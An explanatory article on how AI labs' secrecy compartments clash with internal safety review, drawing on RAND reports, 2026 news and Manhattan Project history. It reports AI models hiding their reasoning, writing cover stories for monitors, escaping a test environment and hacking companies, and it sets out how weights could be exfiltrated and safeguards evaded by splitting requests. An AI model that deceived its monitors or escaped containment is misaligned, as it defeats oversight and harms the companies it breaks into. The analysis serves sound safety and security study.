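# Secrecy and internal safety review in a leading AI project

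## Compartments, safety review and how they conflict

A leading AI project is a company or government programme that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. It wants to keep rivals, criminals and foreign governments from taking its models or learning how it makes them, so it shares details of its work with few people. But it also wants someone to notice if a model, or a plan for using one, is dangerous, and a person can only do that after learning a good deal about the model. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, faced the same conflict in the 1940s. The conflict has become pressing in AI because the leading companies now hold models that the public has never seen.

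### The secrets, and who may know them

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model and alter it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, says that weights "encode the core intelligence of an AI". In October 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, the company gave other outsiders access through an API, which let them send requests and receive answers without getting the file.

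An algorithmic secret is knowledge of how to train or run models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves a model by training it on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had learned the technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained from then on. These secrets are in code, documents and people's heads, and some are simple enough for someone to reveal in a conversation at a party.

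A compartment is a body of secret information open only to named people, whatever general clearance others hold. Projects build compartments because of leak channels, which are any people, devices or documents through which a secret can get out, and insider risk, which is the chance that someone with authorised access will leak, steal or sabotage. OpenAI built a compartment around o1, the model it developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the Financial Times, reports that only colleagues with access to the project could discuss it with the people working on it.

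Such a system follows the need-to-know rule, which means a project tells a person only what that person's own task requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give an invented example in which a Dr. Chen chooses training data at an AI company, in a compartment with the codeword SUMMIT. To choose well, she has to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe changes with the data, but the recipe belongs to another compartment, ALPINE. She does not need the recipe itself, so a researcher inside ALPINE writes her a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, and the company logs the transfer.

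To read someone in is to admit them formally to a compartment. The US Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) sets out the steps for the department's most closely held programmes. Someone who already has access nominates the candidate and explains why the candidate needs to know. Candidates may not nominate themselves. An official then approves or refuses the request, and whoever makes this decision is the compartment's gatekeeper. An approved candidate must sign a secrecy agreement before a briefing explains what the secret is and how to protect it. OpenAI's staff also had to be "read in" to projects, which frustrated some teams and slowed their work together, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

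### What a safety review examines

In an internal safety review, project members who neither built a model nor planned its use examine it for dangers. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team has done this for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping people with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Reviewers often work from a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a company wants a new model to write code on its own machines. In the safety case, the company might argue that the model cannot send its weights anywhere, because those machines have no route to the internet and a separate program checks every command. The evidence would be records of staff trying and failing to get data out. A reviewer looks for any step that does not hold. The staff may have tried only the obvious routes, or the checking program may miss commands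 that the model splits into pieces. The argument also applies only to the stated use, and would no longer hold if someone later connected the machines to the internet.

That example is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, whether or not the public can use it too. Some writers keep the term for models that nobody outside can use. Internal deployment often comes before public release. Anthropic appears to have used its Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 models internally before releasing them, and OpenAI its GPT-5.5, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). A review timed to the public release therefore comes after the company's own staff have started relying on the model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worry most about a model that covertly pursues aims its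 makers did not intend while it helps to build its successors. They want companies to test for this before internal use begins.

### Number, independence and depth

A review's breadth depends on three quantities, and a project can raise any one of them without changing the others.

The number of reviewers is probably the easiest thing to overrate, because reviewers also need to be independent of the builders and of one another. Ten reviewers who answer to the head of the training team, or who all rely on one set of test results, may add little more than one would. A dispute about who reports to whom can therefore be a dispute about safety. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the Preparedness team's responsibilities among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that the research leaders concerned all reported to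 its head of safety (TNW, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Whether the reviewers became less independent depends on who can overrule them, which neither account makes clear.

Depth of access is how much each reviewer may see. With the least access, a reviewer can only type questions and read the answers. Deeper access adds records of the model's behaviour during training, then the training code and the weights. A project can choose levels in between, but it may not do so. An insider told the Financial Times that under OpenAI's early rules "you either had everything or nothing," a remark repeated in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. The company has since refined the policy.

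Suppose a company trains a model called Heron by a method that only twelve people know. Heron writes out its reasoning before it acts. Forty safety reviewers, none of them among the twelve, read thousands of pages of this reasoning from tests, find nothing wrong and approve the model. They do not know that training penalized Heron whenever an automatic checker flagged something in its written reasoning. Heron may have stopped forming bad plans, or it may equally have learned not to write them down, and the reviewers cannot tell which from the tests. A reviewer who knew about the penalty would have pointed this out immediately, but forty more reviewers with only the same pages would add almost nothing.

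Suppose that instead of forty reviewers with limited access, the company clears one reviewer for the compartment and shows her everything. She spots the penalty at once. But her field is training methods, and she knows little about computer security, so she overlooks a password on the test machines that also opens the company's main servers. Any of a dozen colleagues would have caught it, but none of them is allowed to look. If she reports to the manager who runs the twelve, she also lacks independence. He can overrule her about the penalty, and she isn't allowed to describe the disagreement to anyone outside the compartment.

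A situation close to that of the forty reviewers arose publicly in September 2026, when OpenAI released its Astra model. Astra appeared to do less of its thinking in readable text than earlier models, and safety experts wanted to know how it was getting its results, according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). A companion piece, Semafor's *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026), links the change to better performance and to worries about losing control. A company most wants to hide from competitors the techniques that improve its models, and here such a technique was also the first thing a reviewer would ask about.

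### Where the conflict lies

Safety reviewers need to know enough to object, which conflicts with secrecy only where a compartment protects a fact they need. A reviewer checking whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent can begin by asking it, without learning anything about the training method. In Heron's case, the missing fact was part of the training recipe. The size of the conflict therefore depends on how much of a model's danger shows in its behaviour and how much is visible only to someone who knows how the company made it. That is an open technical question, and it gets harder to answer as models get better at recognising tests.

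A summary like Dr. Chen's often won't work for a safety reviewer. Dr. Chen could say in advance that she needed to know how one quantity varied with another, but a reviewer is often looking for a problem that nobody has thought of yet. Need-to-know rules suit this work badly because people must justify access to each fact by a task they can already describe. Dr. Chen's summary was also written by someone inside ALPINE. If a builder chooses what a reviewer reads, the reviewer gains some depth but loses some independence, and a builder who does not see a danger will leave it out in good faith.

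Stricter security makes the conflict between compartments and safety review worse. At the highest of the five protection levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, people who work in one of the most sensitive compartments have no access to any other. This rule is meant to limit a planted spy to one piece of the company's knowledge. But it also rules out the access a safety reviewer needs to consider the training method, the data and the plan for using the model together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that the rule is hard on AI researchers, who often have to combine ideas from several areas. Safety reviewers have to do this too, probably more than researchers do.

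Secrecy can also support safety by making a model's weights harder to steal. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and the project's internal review cannot control how that copy is used. Opening every compartment to every willing reviewer would reduce the risk of missing a safety problem but increase the risk of theft.

### Models the public never sees

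On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Mills that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the people monitoring it, the possibility that Heron's forty reviewers could not rule out. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating a middle course of deploying future frontier models only internally.

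OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

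Mills's sources are unnamed, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests they describe. There is, however, public evidence of both the models' capability and trouble with containing them. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during testing. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, a report for Fortune, notes that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for its test, and that Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring it applies to public versions. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside the labs have not necessarily had much safety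 testing, though he did not link this to any particular incident. These cases bear out Anthropic's sentence about internal models, since other companies were harmed without any model being released.

Keeping a model internal also changes who can review it. Once a company releases a model, anyone with an account can probe it, including academics, rivals and hostile journalists whom the company would never have invited. Their access is shallow, but there are many of them and they don't answer to the company. Outsiders could ask awkward questions about Astra because they could use it. They can't use an unreleased model, and Stix and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge such a model's uses and risks with confidence from public evidence. Only people its maker admits can examine it, so the maker decides how many reviewers there are, whom they answer to and how much they see. The public heard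 about the November debate because some of those people talked to a reporter, which a security department would have to count as a leak.

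## What is kept secret: model weights, training methods and dangerous findings

The employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026 described how unreleased models behaved. Nothing in the published story suggests that they handed over a model's weights or training method. Model behavior, weights and training methods are separate secrets that leak in different ways, and a safety reviewer needs different things from each. Weights are the easiest to keep secret during a review, because a company can let people use a model without letting them copy the file. It can protect a training method, or a model's dangerous discovery, only by limiting who knows about it.

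### Model weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without doing any research. The weights also reveal some of the methods used to make it.

The size of the weights file makes it harder to steal. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, which are the learned numbers in the file, and each takes up two bytes. The file is then two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries a billion bits per second would move it in about four and a half hours. If the company caps all traffic leaving the servers at a million bits per second, the same transfer would take about six months. Security staff would have that time to notice a connection that was always full.

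The cap would barely affect people who only want to read the model's answers. At a million bits per second, 10.8 billion bytes could leave the servers each day. A page of plain text is about 3,000 bytes, so that is 3.6 million pages a day, enough for 18,000 reviewers to read 200 pages each.

The cap has to cover every way data can leave, including on disks carried out of the building. A thief can also shrink the file first by rounding each number to half a byte, which makes the model somewhat worse but cuts the time needed from six months to about 46 days. A company with millions of customers cannot serve them all through such a slow connection, so the cap suits internal research servers better than public ones.

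Companies have given more people access to model weights than the work required. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, assumed that around 1,000 employees at leading US companies could interact with weights in their daily research. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, told Tschirhart and Stockton for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work in the labs would not require direct read access to the full frontier model's weights. If Nevo is right, a company could remove this access from most of its staff without slowing them much.

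Outsiders can copy part of what is in a model's weights without ever obtaining the file. In distillation, someone trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. Researchers have also recovered whole pieces of an OpenAI model by sending it requests over the API. Nevo said that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. A dishonest reviewer could in principle use the same methods, but distillation takes a very large number of answers, and a company can count and log what each reviewer asks.

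Most safety tests only require asking the model questions and reading its answers. For others, a reviewer may want to measure what happens inside the model while it works, or retrain a copy to see whether some hidden behaviour appears. The company can run both of these tests on its own guarded servers and give the reviewer the measurements. Few, if any, common safety tests require the reviewer to take away a copy of the model weights.

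### Training methods

Stolen methods can greatly reduce the computing a thief needs to train a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to bring a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold saving each year. At that rate, someone who stole a full year's advances could spend roughly $100 million to train a model that would otherwise have cost $300 million. The thief would still need chips, data and good engineers, but a thief without them could sell the method to someone who had them.

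Suppose the method fits in a sentence of 200 characters, or 200 bytes. The capped connection that protected the weights for six months would transmit that sentence in less than two thousandths of a second. To delay it for six months, the company would have to slow the connection to about one bit every three hours, and a reviewer could then read only about one letter a day. A thief could also memorize the sentence and avoid using the connection at all.

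Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same point at a public event in March 2025. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets* quotes him as saying that some algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". At about the same time, Dean thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important methods out of a leading US company.

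Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal methods, most of which also work for stealing weights. The six that are specific to methods include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee out in conversation and learning from people who have left the company. The experts they consulted judged that even amateurs could exploit former employees. AI coding assistants that can search all of a company's code are a newer worry, because they may show one team's secrets to another team's staff. Outsiders can also infer some methods from how fast a released model answers and what it gets right.

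A company can reduce these risks by keeping methods in fewer places and training staff to be discreet, but it cannot limit how fast people pass on a method they know. It therefore has to limit who learns the method, and it may leave out safety reviewers.

How much this harms a review depends on the method. A way of storing numbers that halves the cost of training may be very valuable to a competitor but almost useless to a reviewer assessing danger. Details of what the training rewarded and penalised may be less valuable to a competitor, but they can determine whether a reviewer should believe the model's written reasoning, as they did with Heron. A project could keep these two kinds of information in separate compartments and give reviewers access only to the second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest a related boundary between advances useful for AI in general and those specific to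 dangerous capabilities.

Some methods would belong in both compartments. One example is a technique that let a model do less of its thinking in readable text, as Astra appeared to do. Someone also has to decide in advance which facts bear on safety, and in practice the builders will often make that decision.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five levels of protection by the attacker each should withstand. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked out what a company would have to do to keep its methods from the same attackers. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

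| Level | Attacker | Main measures on access and compartments for training methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Ordinary company security, with no compartments; any employee who can log in may be able to read any team's methods |
| 2 | One professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it, mostly on managers' judgement |
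| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Compartments with codewords and their own secrecy agreements; software enforces access and logs transfers |
| 4 | About 100 people with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people approve access to the most sensitive methods; each copy carries a mark that identifies its recipient |
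| 5 | About 1,000 people with several years, up to $1 billion and a state's help | Separate, shielded buildings; government clearance or an equivalent check; no remote work; staff may have to live on site |

The first four levels describe systems that would "likely" stop the attacker. For the fifth, RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim this. The levels rest on expert judgement because testing them would require a foreign intelligence service to attack a company for several years. For the 2026 report, 20 specialists, ten of whom did not attend the workshop, rated how feasible each attack was and how well each defence would work. They agreed on the lower levels and the danger from insiders, but disagreed about costly physical measures such as soundproof rooms. People from intelligence work mostly thought these essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted them.

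The rules begin to seriously obstruct safety reviewers at level 3. At level 2, a reviewer can ask a team's manager how the team trained its model, and the manager can explain. At level 3, the reviewer needs either formal admission or a summary from which an insider has removed the secrets. By level 4, the reviewer may need two people's approval to see the most sensitive methods, and software tracks any notes the reviewer makes on them and restricts where those notes can be sent. A reviewer could still write a frank report on the model, but might not be able to send it to the executive who has to make the decision.

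Some of the security measures could also help safety. Level 2 includes protection for whistleblowers. Level 4 includes compulsory holidays and rotation of duties, so that a substitute may notice something the usual person has overlooked or hidden. RAND intends these measures to catch spies and thieves, but a substitute might also notice that a model is dangerous.

A company can protect its weights and its methods at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe one that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Such a company could keep a state's hackers from its models and still let reviewers learn fairly freely how it trained them, but it would have to accept that a capable spy could probably steal the methods. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a rival would gain from the methods,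 which RAND leaves each company to judge.

### What the AI 2027 forecast expects

Dean also gives weights and methods separate levels, defined by how much an attacker can steal. A company meets a level for weights if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping that level's attacker from stealing its leading model in under two months. Stealing a two-terabyte file in that time requires transferring about three million bits per second without a break. For methods, the company must keep the attacker from getting more than one kilobyte, about a third of a page, of the ten most valuable kilobytes of information from the past month. Dean says stealing weights requires a transfer speed about a million times higher than stealing methods, but the forecast's figures of two terabytes and one kilobyte make it about two billion times higher.

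In the forecast, companies close this gap by siloing, or dividing staff so that few people know much about the newest methods. Dean counts an employee as having privileged access if they may see more than a tenth of the 20 most valuable kilobytes from the past 30 days. About 2,000 people at the leading US company would have such access through 2026. That number would fall to 200 in 2027 and to around 100 by the end of that year. Dean thinks the company could manage with so few informed people because AI systems will by then be doing much of the research.

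Even 200 people with access would be too many to keep out every spy. Dean assumes that 0.5 to 1 per cent of those with access are passing secrets to the other side, a rate based loosely on the Manhattan Project, and that the last Chinese source at the US company loses access only in August 2027. These are guesses inside a scenario, informed partly by anonymous polls at security workshops, but they illustrate how siloing would affect a safety review. Reviewers with full knowledge of the methods would have to be among the last hundred people with access, and each would either displace a researcher or add to the risk of spying.

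A tenth of 20 kilobytes is two kilobytes, or about two-thirds of a page. A description of what the training penalised might be shorter than that, in which case a reviewer who learned only this would not have privileged access under the definition. The description could also be the company's most valuable secret, though often it would not be.

### Compartments at OpenAI

OpenAI limits who can discuss a project, a practice it calls "information tenting". It also keeps internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves an internet connection, as The Decoder reports from the Financial Times. Tenting protects methods, and the offline rule protects weights. OpenAI also began to vet its staff more closely. It sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP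 theft* (2025). DeepSeek was accused of using ChatGPT's answers to train that model. If it did, tenting would not have stopped it, because DeepSeek needed no insider to get those answers.

### Dangerous findings

A dangerous finding is a discovery that lets people who know it do harm. It may be about the model, such as a phrase that switches off its safeguards, or it may be something the model has worked out about the world. Someone who steals it may be able to use it without any AI. As with a training method, someone can reveal it in conversation, and others may discover it independently. Unlike a method, it can become harmless if the people at risk have time to repair whatever it threatens.

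In 2026 AI companies made findings of this sort about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that from that summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

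The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. It wanted them to confine any further work to a small, dedicated team that coordinated closely with the agency. In effect, the NSA was asking for a compartment, as such a restricted group is called in a secret project, and for a large say in who joined it. The New York Times reported the request on 3 December, but neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

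The NSA is also considering whether to require people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources. It may demand to see any significant code-breaking findings first. The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused their work, although VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

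In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. They did not mention a pause, but repeated an argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

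That argument came from Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) was published the day before the joint statement. In it, she accepted that companies should be careful about how they disclose a discovery that threatens systems in use, since people may need time to assess it and repair what it affects. But she opposed slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many independent people have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. She has a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on it.

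The main argument for the NSA's request is the risk of theft. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work, and VandeHei points out that the companies are responsible for their own security. A small team would give a thief fewer people to bribe and fewer computers to break into. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

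Keeping the team small, however, does not prevent someone else from making the same discovery. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would carry out the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Two American companies found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, which supports his view and Goldwasser's. Secrecy can still delay others. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, so on those estimates a Chinese company could find the same weaknesses before they are done. The estimates describe models in general, and the delay in cryptography could be longer or shorter. A delay of a few months would still help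 a bank replace its encryption if it had been told to start.

Goldwasser's distinction between disclosure and research leaves open who should check the findings. Outside cryptographers cannot test the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat, because the companies have withheld the methods behind it. Requiring clearances would also reduce the number of qualified people inside. Reuters' second source said some non-American cryptographers might see their own work classified and then lose access to it. Shutting them out would protect little, since they already know what they found, but it would stop them from correcting mistakes in the work or seeing what colleagues did with it next.

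If the NSA had a right to the first look, it would become a reviewer. It has the expertise and does not answer to the companies, but an agency that breaks codes can also benefit from a weakness that nobody repairs. In this instance it publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption, so it did not keep the general danger secret. Outsiders would find it hard to know whether it did the same every time, since they would learn of a finding only if the agency or a company disclosed it.

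A safety reviewer at one of the companies may be able to decide whether to release a model knowing only that it can find weaknesses in widely used encryption, without seeing the attack itself. That conclusion is much less dangerous to share than the mathematics, although a rival who learned it would know that there is something to look for. Testers need more detail to check the safeguards, which Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening so that their models will not help to develop new attacks. A tester who knows only that an attack exists can ask the model for it in general terms and see it refuse. But someone who wanted the attack might break the problem into innocent-looking pieces of algebra, and the tester has to know roughly what those pieces are to check whether the model would solve them.

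## How the Manhattan Project divided knowledge, and what leaked anyway

The Manhattan Project was a much larger predecessor of the small, closed team that the NSA wanted for code-breaking research in 2026. The US Army took charge of the project in 1942 and had to decide what each person working on an atomic bomb could know. The project employed over 160,000 people at its peak and cost more than $2 billion, according to the historian Stanley Goldberg (1995) in *Big Science*. Alex Wellerstein, another historian, guesses that perhaps 1 per cent of the employees knew before the bombing of Hiroshima that they were making an atomic weapon, as Shapin (2021) reports in *Loose Talk*. That would have been about 1,600 people at the peak. A few of them told the Soviet Union how the plutonium bomb worked.

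### Groves's rule

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, toured its laboratories in 1942 and was appalled at how loosely they guarded their secrets. He later wrote that each person should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else" (quoted in the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*). Under this rule, someone else decided what each person needed to know.

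The project divided employees into small teams and forbade them to inspect or discuss one another's work. Officials split up factory blueprints so that nobody who received a piece could tell what the whole was for. They told suppliers not to make and assemble a part in the same place, and they told plant managers to spread orders for raw materials among several firms. At a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that separated uranium for a bomb, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and its product. Because they knew so little, staff at Oak Ridge could not see that the uranium they were storing could become dangerous.

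At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, badge colour showed what the wearer could know. A review in Inference (2021) quotes the account of the scheme in Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*. Guards and others with yellow badges could enter the technical buildings but could learn nothing classified. Clerks and warehouse staff wore blue and could know names and schedules. Technicians and secretaries wore red and could know a great deal about their own jobs but nothing beyond them. Scientists wore white and had the widest access, but in principle even they received secret data only if their work required it.

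Nobody could travel from one site to another without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Written agreements governed what the sites could tell each other. In June 1943 Groves settled one between Los Alamos and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which was working out how to make plutonium in reactors. The two laboratories could exchange only information that helped both, and only through people named in the agreement. They could not discuss the design of weapons or of the reactors that would produce plutonium in quantity, or compare timetables. The director of Los Alamos or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago to discuss the most sensitive permitted subjects in person. Anyone who needed information outside the agreement had to apply to Groves or his district engineer.

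Very few people could therefore see the whole project. The museum calls Groves the only one, and *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995) adds only his secretary, Gene O'Leary. Both accounts probably exaggerate, since Groves worked under a committee that included the government's two leading science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. But only a handful of people could have noticed a danger that arose from the work of two compartments together, and they were also under the most pressure to finish the bomb.

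### The exception at Los Alamos

Groves chose the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos. Many of the scientists Oppenheimer wanted had already worked under compartmentalization in other war research and strongly opposed it. The laboratory's official history, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), also gives a practical reason for opposing it. Physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers had to solve problems together, many of which they could not anticipate until the work was well under way.

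The Army accepted freer discussion inside the laboratory in return for harsher restrictions around it. It put the site on an isolated mesa, behind two sets of fences. Until the autumn of 1944, staff could not leave a limited local area or meet outside acquaintances except on business or in a personal emergency. In 1943 a rumour spread that someone was secretly opening staff letters. Groves investigated and found no evidence, but by then many of the staff preferred official censorship to suspicion, and censorship began that December.

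The *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943) made Oppenheimer, the scientific director, responsible for secrecy among the civilian staff and their families. Soldiers guarded the fence, but Oppenheimer decided what the scientists could tell one another. Two weeks later, he invited the physicist Enrico Fermi to a three-week conference at the site. He wrote in *Oppenheimer's Invitation to Fermi* (1943) that the staff had much to gain from a leisurely and thorough discussion because earlier work had been so compartmentalized.

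In May 1943 Oppenheimer began a weekly colloquium, which the physicist Hans Bethe had proposed and the physicist Edward Teller organised. Groves objected that it was a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that people who understood the work would better understand why they had to keep quiet about it, according to Seidel in *Here's your damned organization chart*. Groves gave way for the sake of morale and unity, but he forbade any discussion of production schedules or of work at other laboratories. The laboratory admitted only "staff members" to the colloquium, meaning people with a scientific degree or equivalent training, which excluded most technicians.

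Hawkins and colleagues concede that anyone who attended regularly would have had a generally complete and accurate picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. Speakers reduced the risk by skipping matters of military value but little scientific interest, and sometimes by leaving out the numbers. A listener can often spot a flaw in an argument without knowing the numbers, but would miss an error in the numbers themselves. According to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, Oppenheimer tried in a memo that June to find a middle course between the scientists' wishes and Groves's.

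Niels Bohr's arrival in December 1943 is perhaps the best evidence for what the laboratory gained from this policy. Bohr, the Danish founder of much of atomic physics, had escaped the German occupation and came as a consultant under the name Nicholas Baker. He found that practical problems had drawn the physicists away from studying fission itself, the splitting of atoms on which the bomb depended, and that some predictions were unreliable as a result. His questions led to new theory and new experiments. The physicists had not noticed this gap, so they could not have made a need-to-know request about it. Oppenheimer's theorists had made similar use of free discussion in 1942, when they asked whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

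Edward Condon, whom Oppenheimer had chosen as his deputy, left before the colloquium. He resigned on 26 April 1943, after about a month at Los Alamos. He had decided that he would be more use to the war effort back at the research laboratories of Westinghouse, the electrical company he had come from. He told Oppenheimer that the Army's policy meant attempting an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". The policy also depressed him. According to Seidel, his main practical objection was that it would prevent effective contact with the other sites whose work Los Alamos had to fit in with.

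The colloquium did not address that objection, because Groves had excluded the other sites' work from it. Condon turned out to be largely right. Los Alamos had to have a bomb ready when enough uranium or plutonium arrived, but the estimated delivery dates it received in the summer of 1943 were vague and contradictory. The laboratory's governing board said that it could not draw up a schedule and that delays would certainly follow. Groves's side did not agree to let Oppenheimer visit the Oak Ridge plants until November. The problem eased in the spring of 1944, mainly because material had begun to arrive.

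### Did compartments delay the bomb?

Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, told a committee of Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He said the project's compartments had stopped scientists from realising that they could produce enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium needed for a bomb. They had failed to put two and two together, he said, "because the two two's were in a different compartment."

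Going by Szilard's dates, his claim that compartments delayed the project by eighteen months is mainly a criticism of Groves's predecessors. A government research committee imposed strict compartments on uranium work in June 1940, more than two years before Groves took over. By late 1941, about a year and a half later, an expert panel had told Bush that a bomb was virtually certain with enough effort, and he had ordered engineering studies of the plants. To have lost eighteen months in the way Szilard described, scientists would have needed the missing insight almost as soon as the compartments began. Goldberg gives other reasons for the slow start. By the summer of 1941 none of the six or seven methods of separating uranium had produced definitive results, and some of Bush's advisers doubted that a bomb would be ready in time for the war. Szilard may have been right that compartments delayed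 the project, but eighteen months looks like an upper limit.

Groves thought that compartments had saved time by making his people "stick to their knitting", as he put it, instead of satisfying their curiosity. Goldberg's reassessment of him gives this defence some support. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995), an article in Physics Today, argues that the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many critical components, and that Groves understood this. Earlier histories of the project had dwelt on the brilliance of the scientists, many of whom regarded Groves as a bureaucrat in their way. Isenstein writes that Goldberg portrays him as a gifted organiser who divided an enormous task into manageable pieces and put them back together.

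If Goldberg is right, the scientists' irritation is a poor measure of how much compartments harmed the whole project. Most of the 160,000 employees were building or running plants, and a construction worker at Oak Ridge did not need to understand fission to work quickly. But this does not rebut Szilard's complaint that an earlier insight would have let the Army start the plants sooner, or show that compartments made the scientists more efficient. Groves had allowed an exception for the laboratory with the most uncertain research, so its success is hardly evidence for the strict rule.

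Some of the milder critics are more persuasive because they wanted the project to keep its secrets. In December 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, suggested exempting more responsible people from compartmentalization. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried in June 1943 that the rules for exchange between Chicago and Los Alamos might be too strict. James Franck, a Chicago physicist who disliked the system, said in September 1945 that the Army's officers had been unrelenting about secrecy out of necessity. He also said that the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time, though no experiment exists that could show how many months were lost.

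### Three spies with different access

Groves's security staff opened letters and monitored telephone lines but did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos, as Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?*. They learned of the spying there only after the war. Shapin says Groves had worried more about careless talk than about Soviet agents, and his precautions suited that worry. Censors might stop an indiscreet letter, but reading the mail would not stop a spy from handing papers to a courier.

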